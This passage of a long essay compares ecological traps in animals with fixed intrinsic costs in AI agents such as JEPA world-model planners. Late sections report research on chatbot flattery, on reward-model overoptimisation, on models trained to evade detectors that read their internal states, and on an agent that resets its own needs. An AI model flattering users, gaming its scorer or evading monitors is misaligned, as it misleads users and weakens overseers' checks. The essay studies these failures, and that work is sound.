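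Nobody measured how much the bottles harmed the beetles. The 1983 paper includes a photograph of ants attacking a male on a bottle. In *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (Live Science, 2011), Rentz recalled pieces of many beetles lying around the more attractive bottles, and Gwynne said that females were "probably losing mates". The brewery later dropped the bumps, but neither man could confirm that it did so for the beetles. The case is convincing evidence of a misdirected response, but the evidence of harm to the population is close to anecdote.

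Gwynne's explanation for the error is that sperm is cheap, so males can afford to be indiscriminate. With invented numbers, let a successful mating be worth 100 units and a mistaken attempt cost 1. If p is the chance that an object is a female, a male gains on average when

100p > 1 − p

which is true for any p above about 1%. If ants raise the cost of a mistake to 25, p has to exceed 20%. A male whose ancestors made only harmless mistakes would still respond at 1%. His detector would be no less accurate than theirs, but it would now respond far too readily.

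### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies mate in swarms and lay their eggs on water, but near Budapest they also laid them on a dry road. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998), Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics studied this behavior in six species beside a mountain creek.

Light that reflects off smooth water becomes horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Many water insects use this polarisation to find water, but dark, smooth asphalt polarises light in the same way.

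The researchers laid test sheets on the road at dusk and counted how many mayflies landed on a patch 10 centimetres square in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The researchers also measured the reflected light, which let them distinguish polarisation from brightness.

| Surface | Brightness, with foil at 100 | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies landing |
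|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Many |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Many on the smooth, dark patches |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Hardly any |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Hardly any |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Hardly any |

Brightness did not explain the choice, since the matt black cloth was about as bright as the black plastic but attracted almost no mayflies. Temperature did not explain it either, since the sheets were equally warm. When the researchers slowly carried the black plastic away, the swarm followed it, but only while they held it level. When they held it upright, it no longer polarised the light horizontally.

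The asphalt polarised light more evenly than the creek, where ripples, stones and shade made the polarisation patchy. In this respect, the road gave a clearer signal of water than the creek did. The asphalt was also warmer, which kept the mayflies active for about 15 minutes longer.

A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg laid on asphalt dies. Of the three animal cases here, this one has the best-measured cue. But the choice tests compared artificial sheets with each other and not with the creek, so they do not show what share of the females chose the road over the water.

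Other features of roads can add to the error. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) describes female mayflies that fly upstream before laying and turn to follow the road where it bridges the creek. *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context* (Robertson, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) reports that street lighting can make asphalt more attractive to water insects. The lamps resemble the moon, which insects use to steer, and the lamplight becomes polarised when it reflects off the road. Engineers who tested a detector on lamps and roads separately could miss this combined effect.

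### Turtle hatchlings and artificial light

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and have to reach the water without a parent. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* explains that hatchlings have an innate tendency to crawl towards the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach is over the sea. They also move away from dark shapes such as dunes. A lit hotel behind the beach can therefore attract them inland.

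*Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) examined tracks from 1,048 nests on a heavily built-up part of Florida's west coast. At 377 nests, or 36%, at least five hatchlings had gone the wrong way. On average, 54% of the hatchlings from those nests were disoriented. About 39% of the disoriented hatchlings still reached the sea, and the researchers presumed the rest died.

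If all the nests had been the same size, these figures would mean that about 19% of hatchlings were disoriented (0.36 × 0.54) and about 12% died as a result (0.19 × 0.61). The true death rate is probably lower, because people and tides had erased some of the tracks that led to the water.

Pinellas County is also far from typical, as the statewide average in 2018 was 3% of nests. Erb and Wyneken (2019) followed 1,089 hatchlings at five beaches on Florida's east coast and found that 7.6% failed to reach the sea, from all causes combined (*Nest-to-Surf Mortality of Loggerhead Sea Turtle (Caretta caretta) Hatchlings*). Ghost crabs were the main cause at three beaches and night herons at a fourth. Erb and Wyneken had expected disorientation to be worse, but disoriented hatchlings made up the largest group of deaths only at urban Boca Raton, where 32 crawled into the vegetation and did not return.

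The hatchlings' response to light still works well on most beaches, and better conditions reduce the errors elsewhere. In Pinellas County, disorientation was more common on darker nights, perhaps because moonlight makes lamps stand out less. Nests high on the beach, where dunes can block the lamps, had fewer problems than those in the middle. Florida recommends shielded, long-wavelength lamps, such as amber ones, although amber light can still mislead hatchlings. All of these factors change what the hatchlings see without changing their innate response.

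Even good counts on the beach don't show whether lighting reduces the number of adult turtles. According to *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*, turtles take decades to mature, so researchers would have to follow them for that long to find out.

### Cuckoos, which evolve to exploit the response

Cuckoos that get more food from their hosts leave more descendants, so selection can find weaknesses in a host's parental response, much as the image search found weaknesses in monkey neurons. Roads also attract mayflies, but no similar process makes them more attractive over time.

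A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest and then needs as much food as a whole brood. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) found that reed warblers brought less food to a single blackbird chick than to a cuckoo chick of similar size. When a loudspeaker beside the blackbird played the begging calls of either a cuckoo chick or a full brood of reed warblers, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo.

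In 1999 the same team showed that the parents combine how much open mouth they see with how fast they hear calls. A single cuckoo chick shows less open mouth than a brood of warblers but calls very fast. If, in invented units, a brood of four warbler chicks scores 4 for mouths and 4 for calls, a cuckoo that scores only 2 for its mouth can reach the same total of 8 by raising its calls to 6. As with the gulls' dummy eggs, an exaggerated cue makes up for a weak one.

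The chick of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, has a patch of yellow skin under each wing that serves as a false mouth when the chick displays it while begging. Tanaka and Ueda (2005) saw hosts trying to put food into the patches, and the hosts brought less food after the researchers dyed the patches black.

Hosts can defend themselves by rejecting cuckoo eggs. Davies and Brooke found in the 1980s that reed warblers often threw out model eggs unlike their own, while dunnocks accepted them. Cuckoo eggs closely match the host's in reed warbler nests but not in dunnock nests, as expected if rejection drives the evolution of better copies. Brooke and colleagues found that reed warblers at Wicken Fen in England rejected odd eggs at 75% of nests in 1985–86 but at only 25% in 1997, after cuckoos had become much rarer. This drop was too fast for genetic change alone, so the birds probably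 adjust their behaviour to the risk from cuckoos.

Some birds can spot a slightly wrong egg, yet will feed a cuckoo chick many times their own weight. Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in 1993. A young pair can learn what its eggs look like from its first clutch because most of the eggs will be its own, even if a cuckoo has added one. If the pair learned to recognize its chicks in the same way and a cuckoo hatched in its first nest, it would see only the cuckoo, learn that cuckoos are its young, and reject its real chicks in later years. Because learned recognition depends on the first examples, accepting every chick can be the safer rule.

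Some hosts can reject cuckoo chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) reported that superb fairy-wrens abandon about 40% of the chicks of one cuckoo species. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues (2012) later found that fairy-wren mothers call to their eggs, and that the chicks' begging calls contain a note they learned from their mother before hatching. The note works like a password, and a cuckoo has less time to learn it because it hatches sooner. The innate part of the system only has to specify that mother and chicks should share a note, not which note it is.

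### Which food property makes people overeat

People have also changed their own food supply, but biologists rarely call the result a "trap". *Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that the usual term for humans is evolutionary mismatch, and that a standard example is overeating sugar where it is plentiful.

Hall and colleagues (2019) compared a diet of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, with a minimally processed diet. Twenty adults lived at a research hospital and ate each diet for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, while they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed diet.

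The participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. If those ratings are accurate, people did not overeat simply because the food tasted better, so the result differs from the case of a gull choosing the bigger egg. The experiment showed that the diet affected intake, but not which property of the diet was responsible. The solid ultra-processed food had almost twice as many calories per gram, and people ate it faster. The researchers also had to add fibre to drinks to match the fibre content of the two diets.

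Eating rate could matter because the gut's fullness signal is delayed. If a person stops eating when the signal arrives after 20 minutes, the meal comes to 600 kilocalories at 30 kilocalories a minute and 1,000 at 50, even though the signal works as it should in both cases. Later trials support this idea. Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight Japanese men an ultra-processed diet and a non-ultra-processed diet for a week each. The men ate about 800 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet and chewed less per calorie. The Dutch Restructure trial (2025) compared two mostly ultra-processed diets with different textures. People ate about 370 fewer kilocalories a day on the diet whose texture slowed their eating.

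Others put more emphasis on calories per gram, or on "hyper-palatable" combinations such as fat with salt, which are rare in nature. Hall's group began a second trial to separate the effects of these properties from those of processing itself. In preliminary results that Hall described in 2024, people ate roughly 1,000 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet that was both calorie-dense and hyper-palatable than on a minimally processed diet. They ate about 800 more when the ultra-processed food was only calorie-dense, and most of the excess disappeared when it was neither.

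Dicken and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test under more ordinary conditions, delivering food to 55 adults in England who ate each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guidelines. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed one. Processing still made a difference, but people did not gain weight on ultra-processed food when its overall nutritional composition was good. They had mostly eaten a poorer ultra-processed diet before the trial, which would explain why they lost weight on both diets.

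Current evidence suggests that calories per gram and eating speed explain much of the overeating, and "ultra-processed" is a rough label for foods that are often calorie-dense and quick to eat. Additives or something else about processing may also matter. Researchers still disagree about what makes hunger lead to overeating, even though hunger is among the best-understood drives in biology and they can control every meal in a study.

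### Flattery, company and screens

Writers have also described pornography, television and social media as superstimuli for humans. This claim needs evidence, at a minimum, that people choose the artificial version as readily as the natural one and are worse off for it, and popularity alone does not show this.

In one of the better experiments on social media, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. They became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and many used the site less afterwards. Most people would still have wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another month. This is only weak evidence of a trap, because the effect on happiness was small and people get news and contact with friends from the site as well as whatever appeals to an innate drive.

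Evidence on whether AI companions reduce loneliness is mixed. In several experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot for four weeks. Those who used theirs more were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

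Flattery comes closer to meeting the test. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots that did or did not take their side. After talking to the flattering version, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The wish for approval, which Byrnes treats as an innate drive, may explain the preference. The experiments did not measure how long the effects lasted or whether anyone lost a friend.

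None of these studies traces the response to an innate circuit. Mice need touch to satisfy their drive for company, but people can find comfort in typed words, so people must learn a great deal before a chatbot can affect that drive.

### How animals and people get out

Some populations evolve away from innate responses that have become harmful in a changed environment. Altermatt and Ebert (2016) collected ermine moth larvae from dark places and from places with long-standing light pollution, raised them under the same conditions and released the adults near a lamp. Moths from the lit places flew to it about 30% less often, and because all the moths were raised alike, the difference is probably inherited. In Australia, where people introduced poisonous cane toads in 1935, Phillips and Shine (2006) found that black snakes from areas with the toads were less willing to eat them and better able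 to survive their poison.

A model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* suggests that rapid evolution could save many trapped populations. It also predicts that extinction is more likely when a good habitat deteriorates than when people add a new bad one. This makes sense because adding a bad habitat still leaves animals the old one to return to.

*Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses both evolution and learning as ways for native species to cope with invaders. In Australia, quolls, which are small marsupial predators, die from eating cane toads. O'Donnell and colleagues (2010) trained captive quolls to avoid the toads by feeding them small dead ones containing a drug that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls were less likely to attack toads and survived longer than untrained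 quolls. The training relied on the same kind of delayed learning about illness that made mice avoid grape Kool-Aid.

An animal can learn this way only if it survives its mistake and can connect it with the consequences. A large toad kills a quoll at the first bite, a mayfly never finds out what happened to its eggs, and a hatchling that dies in a car park has no chance to learn. Animals may also overcorrect. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* counts both using bad new things and avoiding safe ones as errors.

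People have the advantage of being able to learn from other people's mistakes. In Look AHEAD, an American trial with more than 5,000 overweight adults with type 2 diabetes, half of those who received intensive coaching on diet and exercise weighed at least 5% less after eight years than at the start, compared with 36% of those who received only basic support and education. Many people can evidently resist a strong drive for years, but half of the coached group did not maintain even a 5% loss, despite getting more help than most people ever do.

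Contraception lets people follow the sex drive while having fewer children. Most people who use it would call it a success, though a biologist who counted only offspring might call it a trap. The usual test for a trap measures harm by survival and reproduction, because selection acts on those and animals can't be asked about anything else. Judging harm in people, or in a machine whose designers have their own purposes, requires first deciding what the drive is for.

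### How often drives misfire

In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (2006), Robertson and Hutto found only a few solid examples of ecological traps and thought much of the evidence others had cited was weak. They concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. *Ecological traps* (2016) noted that most research had looked at a few neighbouring patches of habitat, which reveals little about whole populations.

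A severe trap may barely affect a population if few animals meet it. Let w be the average number of surviving daughters that a female would leave if she avoided the trap, and let q be the share of females that lose everything to it. The population holds its size if

(1 − q)w ≥ 1

A population with w = 1.25 can lose up to 20% of its females' offspring in this way without declining, while one with w = 1.02 starts to decline if it loses more than 2%. The mayfly experiments and beetle observations do not give q or w.

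Published cases cannot show how often animals respond harmfully to new objects, because people write about beetles that are attracted to bottles but seldom about those that ignore them. Suppose that 1,000 species each meet a new object and ten respond harmfully. If biologists publish eight of those ten cases and four of the 990 uneventful ones, two-thirds of the published cases will describe a harmful response, although only 1% of the species had one. Harmful responses can also be underreported, since an inconspicuous insect laying its eggs in the wrong place may go unnoticed.

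Published effects may be too large as well. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude* examined 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology and estimated that typical studies had a 15% chance of detecting a real effect and exaggerated effects about fourfold. These are field-wide averages and do not mean that the mayfly counts are wrong, since the difference between 530 landings and 10 is large.

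To estimate how often innate responses misfire, researchers would have to choose a sample of species and new objects before knowing how the animals respond, then report every result. The turtle surveys come closest to this because they also count nests from which every hatchling went straight to the sea. The share of nests with misdirected hatchlings was 3% across Florida but 36% in Pinellas County.

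## Experiments with fixed costs in machines

Engineers can install a known drive in an agent, run the agent thousands of times and record every failure, whereas field biologists have little control over which drive they test or how often an animal meets something that misleads it. So far, engineers have tested only separate parts of LeCun's design. Some have built planners that score imagined states, and others have given simulated agents bodily needs, searched for useful rewards by simulated evolution, or measured what happens when a program optimises against a frozen scorer.

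### Planning towards a picture

LeCun calls his preferred kind of world model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, because it predicts the code of a future input instead of its pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, used one to control a robot arm. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and froze it. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor to predict how a movement of the arm would change the code.

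To set the robot a task, a person gives it a picture of the finished result. The cost of a sequence of actions is

E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the code of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted code after T actions, and z_g is the code of the goal picture. The bars mean that the planner adds up the absolute differences between the two codes. If the predicted code were (0.2, 0.7) and the goal (0.5, 0.9), the cost would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

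The planner tries 800 possible actions, draws new ones around the best of them, and repeats this for ten rounds, which takes about 16 seconds. The arm then makes one movement and the planner starts again. Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot actions.

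| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the smaller differences mean little, but the planner clearly works. A robot can therefore choose useful actions using a cost computed only from learned codes, as LeCun proposed. But this cost is not intrinsic, because a person replaces it whenever the task changes. For picking up and placing, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the robot switched between them after a fixed number of steps.

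The goal picture avoids one part of the grounding problem. The same encoder processes the picture and the camera image, so if an update rotated the code, the encoded goal would rotate with it. An immutable module could store a picture and re-encode it after every update. But a picture specifies everything in a scene, including what doesn't matter. If the goal were a photograph of a contented man in his kitchen, the cost would be high for a contented man in his garden, and possibly lower for the same man wincing in the kitchen.

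Even for moving objects, distance between codes can be a poor guide. In one reaching test, the V-JEPA 2 cost was lowest for a movement in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one, though the robot could make up the difference at the next step. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) points out that success often depends on an object's position and orientation, which the distance between codes may not reflect. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) adds that an encoder may leave out physical information the planner needs, in which case no cost function that takes the code as input can respond to it.

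### The costs in newer planners

Most of the 2026 systems still use a picture to specify the goal. For *RoboJEPA* (2026), researchers made the picture by running the arm through a preset motion and putting the object in place by hand. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also uses only visual goals, and it succeeded in 86.1% of simulated robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of the earlier model. Changing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success to 58.3% with the same goal cost, so much of the recent progress has probably come from better prediction. The planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) also only compares imagined codes with the code of a goal.

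Some researchers have tried to learn a better cost. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trains the world model only on the observed outcomes of actions and uses a learned cost to measure the distance to a goal. A learned cost can do worse than a simple one. In a block-pushing task from *Progress-JEPA* (2026), the learned distance alone succeeded in about 69% of episodes, compared with about 85% for plain distance, though training the learned distance seems to have improved the code that both versions used. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, instead trains the code itself so that distance within it approximates the remaining cost of reaching a goal.

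In LeCun's terms, these learned costs serve as the critic. They estimate how far away a goal is, but a person still chooses the goal.

The drives on LeCun's list are largely absent, including those that need no understanding of people. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the usual planning cost as a goal term plus a penalty for uncertainty. It notes that no current JEPA world model calculates a further term that would make the agent seek out a wide range of states. Such a term would roughly match what LeCun means by curiosity. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes a software library that also uses simple distances, and leaves learned costs to future work.

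*Spectral-Target* comes closest to testing one of LeCun's guardrails. It trained an extra output to estimate physical quantities from the latent state, which let the planner take explicit physical rules into account. LeCun suggested this method of adding outputs for known variables in 2022. It works for position or speed because engineers can measure the correct values.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes LeCun's cost module, and its working example of planning uses the distance to an encoded goal as the cost. A search found no published JEPA planner with a separate intrinsic cost module, with or without social terms, though a company may have an unpublished one. A Financial Express article about AMI Labs mentions "hard-coded safety guardrails" but doesn't describe a module that contains them.

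### Rewarding the return to a set point

Researchers outside the JEPA programme have built many agents with fixed, body-like drives. An influential formula comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They describe the body as a list of quantities h₁ to h_N, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal value or set point hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points:

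D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

An outcome K changes the body from H to H + K, and its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose m and n are both 2, so that D is ordinary distance, and the set points for energy and water are both 10. An animal with 6 units of energy and 7 of water has a drive of √(4² + 3²) = 5. A meal that adds 4 units of energy reduces the drive to 3, so its reward is 2. A second meal of the same size would raise energy to 14 and the drive back to 5, for a reward of −2. The reward for eating also depends on thirst. If the animal had started with 10 units of water, the first meal would have reduced the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4.

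LeCun's planner adds up costs, while this formula rewards reductions in cost. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the two aims lead to the same behaviour if the agent gives less weight to later events. Without such discounting, the total reward along a path depends only on where it starts and ends, so an agent might pass through a dangerous state on the way.

Food takes time to change the body, so in the theory an animal estimates K from taste and smell and receives the reward immediately. This estimate can be wrong. If saccharin tastes like 4 units of energy, the animal in the example gets a reward of 2, but its energy stays at 6 units. The reward thus comes from a fixed function whose input can be wrong, like the output of the cost module in an agent whose world model makes mistakes.

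The assumption that the brain estimates K from taste alone explains why thirsty animals in an older experiment worked for water in the mouth but not for water delivered directly to the stomach. It cannot explain why a signal from the gut leads mice to prefer sugar. The formula for the drive may still be right, but the brain evidently has more than one way to estimate K.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews later versions, including one in which separate learners, one for each need, compete to choose the action. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to diet. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a physical robot, Reachy, that has needs for food, drink and play and acts on whichever is furthest from its set point.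 Reachy's designers define each need as a variable, so its drives can always read the need directly from that variable.

### A pain signal without a pain cost

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) tested how much a machine gains from an artificial sense of pain. In one simulation, each machine in a fleet can do eight kinds of work, one of which damages it. The damaging kind differs between machines, and a machine cannot identify it before the first incident. The third incident destroys the machine. Maass trained agents over many simulated lives and then removed one component at a time.

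| Version | Share of machines destroyed |
|---|---|
| Pain signal, memory of it and a cost for pain | 15% |
| No signal | 55% |
| No memory | 53% |
| No cost for pain | 9%, not reliably different from 15% |

The last version resembles pain asymbolia, as Maass notes, because the agent senses the damage but assigns it no cost. Unlike patients with the condition, these agents protected themselves. They could earn no more reward once destroyed, so training had already given them a reason to avoid destruction, and they could use the damage signal to identify what to avoid.

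A pain sensor seems to matter more than a pain cost when damage already lowers an agent's score on another objective and the agent has learned this over many lives. That is doubtful for LeCun's agent, which has one body and might have to protect it before it understood what damage leads to. The result also gives no reason to drop a cost for other people's pain, since an agent may lose nothing when someone else gets hurt.

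### A fixed drive with a social term

The experiment closest to LeCun's empathy drive is in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). In the simplest version, one simulated agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

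High energy gives an agent a drive of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and low energy gives −ln 0.05, or about 3. The researchers coupled the two agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner

These settings imply the following expected values after one step if the possessor has high energy and the partner has low energy.

| | Eat | Pass |
|---|---|---|
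| Possessor's own drive | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Half of the partner's drive | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Without the coupling, eating is better because passing food carries a small risk of going hungry, but passing is much better once the coupling is added. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times, and agents learned to share only with the coupling. Letting the possessor observe the partner's energy without the coupling made almost no difference, but an agent with both the coupling and this information learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it. Like the human case reports, this shows that information about a need can be present without a motive to meet it.

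In those runs the simulator gave the possessor the partner's exact state. The researchers then removed this shortcut and gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network calculates from the agent's energy. The possessor observes both its own expression and its own energy, so it can learn to estimate energy from an expression. It then applies this to the partner's expression. This also led to sharing once the estimates were accurate enough.

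The method resembles Byrnes's idea that people learn labels for feelings from their own case. It is useful evidence that such a scheme can work, and only the decoder has to learn. But the fixed network was identical in both agents, so an expression meant the same thing in both. A robot could learn little about a human face from its own signs of a low battery. The partner also had a single need and no way to hide or fake it, and the agents used ordinary reinforcement learning without a world model for planning. To transfer the result to LeCun's agent, engineers would need another source of labels for human feelings and a decoder that keeps learning as the latent state changes.

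### Letting evolution choose the reward

Engineers could also copy evolution and select the drives that lead to good results, instead of writing them by hand. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that lived among plants, trees and predators. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life, like an intrinsic cost. The other controlled its actions and learned to repeat those that improved the rating. Creatures with useful ratings tended to leave more offspring. Populations with both evolution and learning did better in the long run than those with only one.

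Ackley and Littman also described "shielding", in which a harmful rating could persist once creatures were born with good behaviour, because it had little chance to affect what they did. An engineer who judged a drive by the agent's behaviour could similarly miss a fault that might emerge only after further learning.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg put the idea in a general form in 2010. An agent learns from a reward function r, while the designer judges its whole life h by a separate fitness function F. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

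r* = argmax_r E[F(h) | r]

In one simulated world, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and its fitness depended only on how much it ate. The reward functions that produced the highest fitness also rewarded it for opening boxes. This helped even when food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, because it had practised opening boxes by then. A good drive can therefore differ from the designer's aim, much as hunger differs from reproductive success.

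Later work has mostly made the search for reward functions faster. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the reward function by gradient ascent, changing it in whatever direction improved the agent's performance on the real task. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as code, test them in a simulator and revise the best. These rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

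These methods could well improve drives for walking or handling objects. They are less helpful for empathy, because the search needs a reliable measure of fitness. Ackley and Littman's creatures died if their drives were bad enough, and Eureka's simulator calculated whether a robot hand had turned a pen. To evolve a concern for human welfare, somebody would have to measure each trial agent's effect on the welfare of real people, and most of those agents would have bad drives. The reward functions in these experiments also took their inputs from sensors, game screens or simulator variables, whereas LeCun's fixed cost would take a learned latent state. A search would have to find a function that worked for every code the agent might learn.

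### Does a fixed readout stay accurate?

The experiments with JEPA planners do not test a cost function that stays the same while the agent continues to learn from new experience. Assran and colleagues froze their encoder before training the predictor. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains both together, but it learns from a fixed set of recordings.

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, comes closer. Davari and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting in image classifiers both by testing the old output layer on the changed network and by fitting a new linear layer to the network's current code. The old layer often lost far more accuracy than the new one. Much of the information was still there, but the old layer could no longer extract it, as in the rotation example. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in real networks, although an abrupt change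 of task probably causes faster drift than a robot's gradually widening experience would.

Companies that run image-search systems have a similar difficulty, because a new encoder makes their stored codes useless. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues (2020) froze the old classifier and trained the new encoder so that the old classifier still gave the right labels. Engineers could use a frozen intrinsic cost in the same way, so that the world model would have to keep its code compatible with the cost but could change in other respects. Like refitting, this would preserve only the distinctions in the labelled scenes.

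A cost predictor that keeps learning has an easier task than a frozen one. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), simulated robots had to limit a cost based on their speed, and the researchers trained an output of the world model to predict that cost. They compared its predictions with the actual cost over the first million interactions. In one test, the actual cost stayed at zero until about 400,000 interactions, and the output neither predicted costs too early nor missed the change. Because the simulator supplied the correct cost throughout, the experiment is evidence that a predictor can stay accurate with continued training, but not that it would stay accurate if frozen. It also depends on having correct values to train on, which nobody has for human pain.

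Neural activity in the brain also drifts. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded from the smell cortex of mice for weeks and found that a classifier fitted to the first day's activity did little better than chance a month later. The drift was slower when the mice smelled the odours every day. If an innate circuit uses signals from such an area, its connection to that area must be kept up to date, which is a reason to favour proposals in which sensory signals keep training the readout.

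### Ten bad plans out of 10,000

The other predicted failure does not require any drift. Suppose a robot compares 10,000 plans and a frozen scorer rates 99.9% of them correctly. The lowest cost among these is 0.2. The scorer gives the other ten plans a cost of almost zero, although each would seriously hurt somebody. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest cost will always choose one of those ten, despite the scorer's low error rate.

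A less thorough planner would be less likely to find one of the ten, but searches of this size are already normal. The V-JEPA 2 planner scores 800 samples in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 for every movement of the arm. Its designers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the model had seen few larger ones. This keeps the search close to situations where the predictions are reliable, but it also prevents the agent from trying anything very new.

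The example assumes the worst kind of error. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a more typical case in 2022 with language models. They used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, froze them, and used them to select high-scoring answers. As the selection became stricter, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

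When a program simply picked the best of n answers, they could describe the true score with

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the scorer. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score rises from 0.90 for the best of 10 answers to a peak of 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, then falls slowly to 1.22 for the best of 10,000 and 1.02 for the best of a million.

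Larger scorers with more training data were more robust. Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several scorers, so that an answer had to satisfy all of them, and found that this greatly reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that this approach helped but did not eliminate the problem, because scorers trained in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes.

A frozen empathy classifier would probably show the same trend, since it too would be an imperfect copy of human judgement. The specific numbers don't apply to it, because Gao and colleagues selected text rather than physical actions, and their "true" score came from another network. A robot's planner would also search differently, since it could follow the slope of its cost but could reach only outcomes its body can produce.

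The more recent *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) trained language models to evade detectors that read their internal states, so the network changed while its scorer stayed fixed. Detectors that scored each word fragment separately were easy to evade, but some that combined evidence across a whole text remained effective. This training deliberately rewarded evasion. LeCun's encoder would learn from prediction errors, so its training would not reward evasion unless engineers also used the intrinsic cost to train it. This is a good reason to use the cost only for choosing actions.

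### Resetting the need instead of meeting it

An agent can also change what the scorer measures without altering the scorer itself. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using a drive modeled on Keramati and Gutkin's. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It has three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. It earns a reward for relieving them. In some runs it also has a button that sets all three needs to zero.

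Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, and the drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Pressing the button earns 0.75 at once. The needs then grow back, and the agent loses as much reward from this growth as it would earn by relieving them again. Over a whole run, it therefore cannot get more than 0.75 from its drives, however often it presses. Solving the task quickly adds almost 1. In every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more than any way of failing it.

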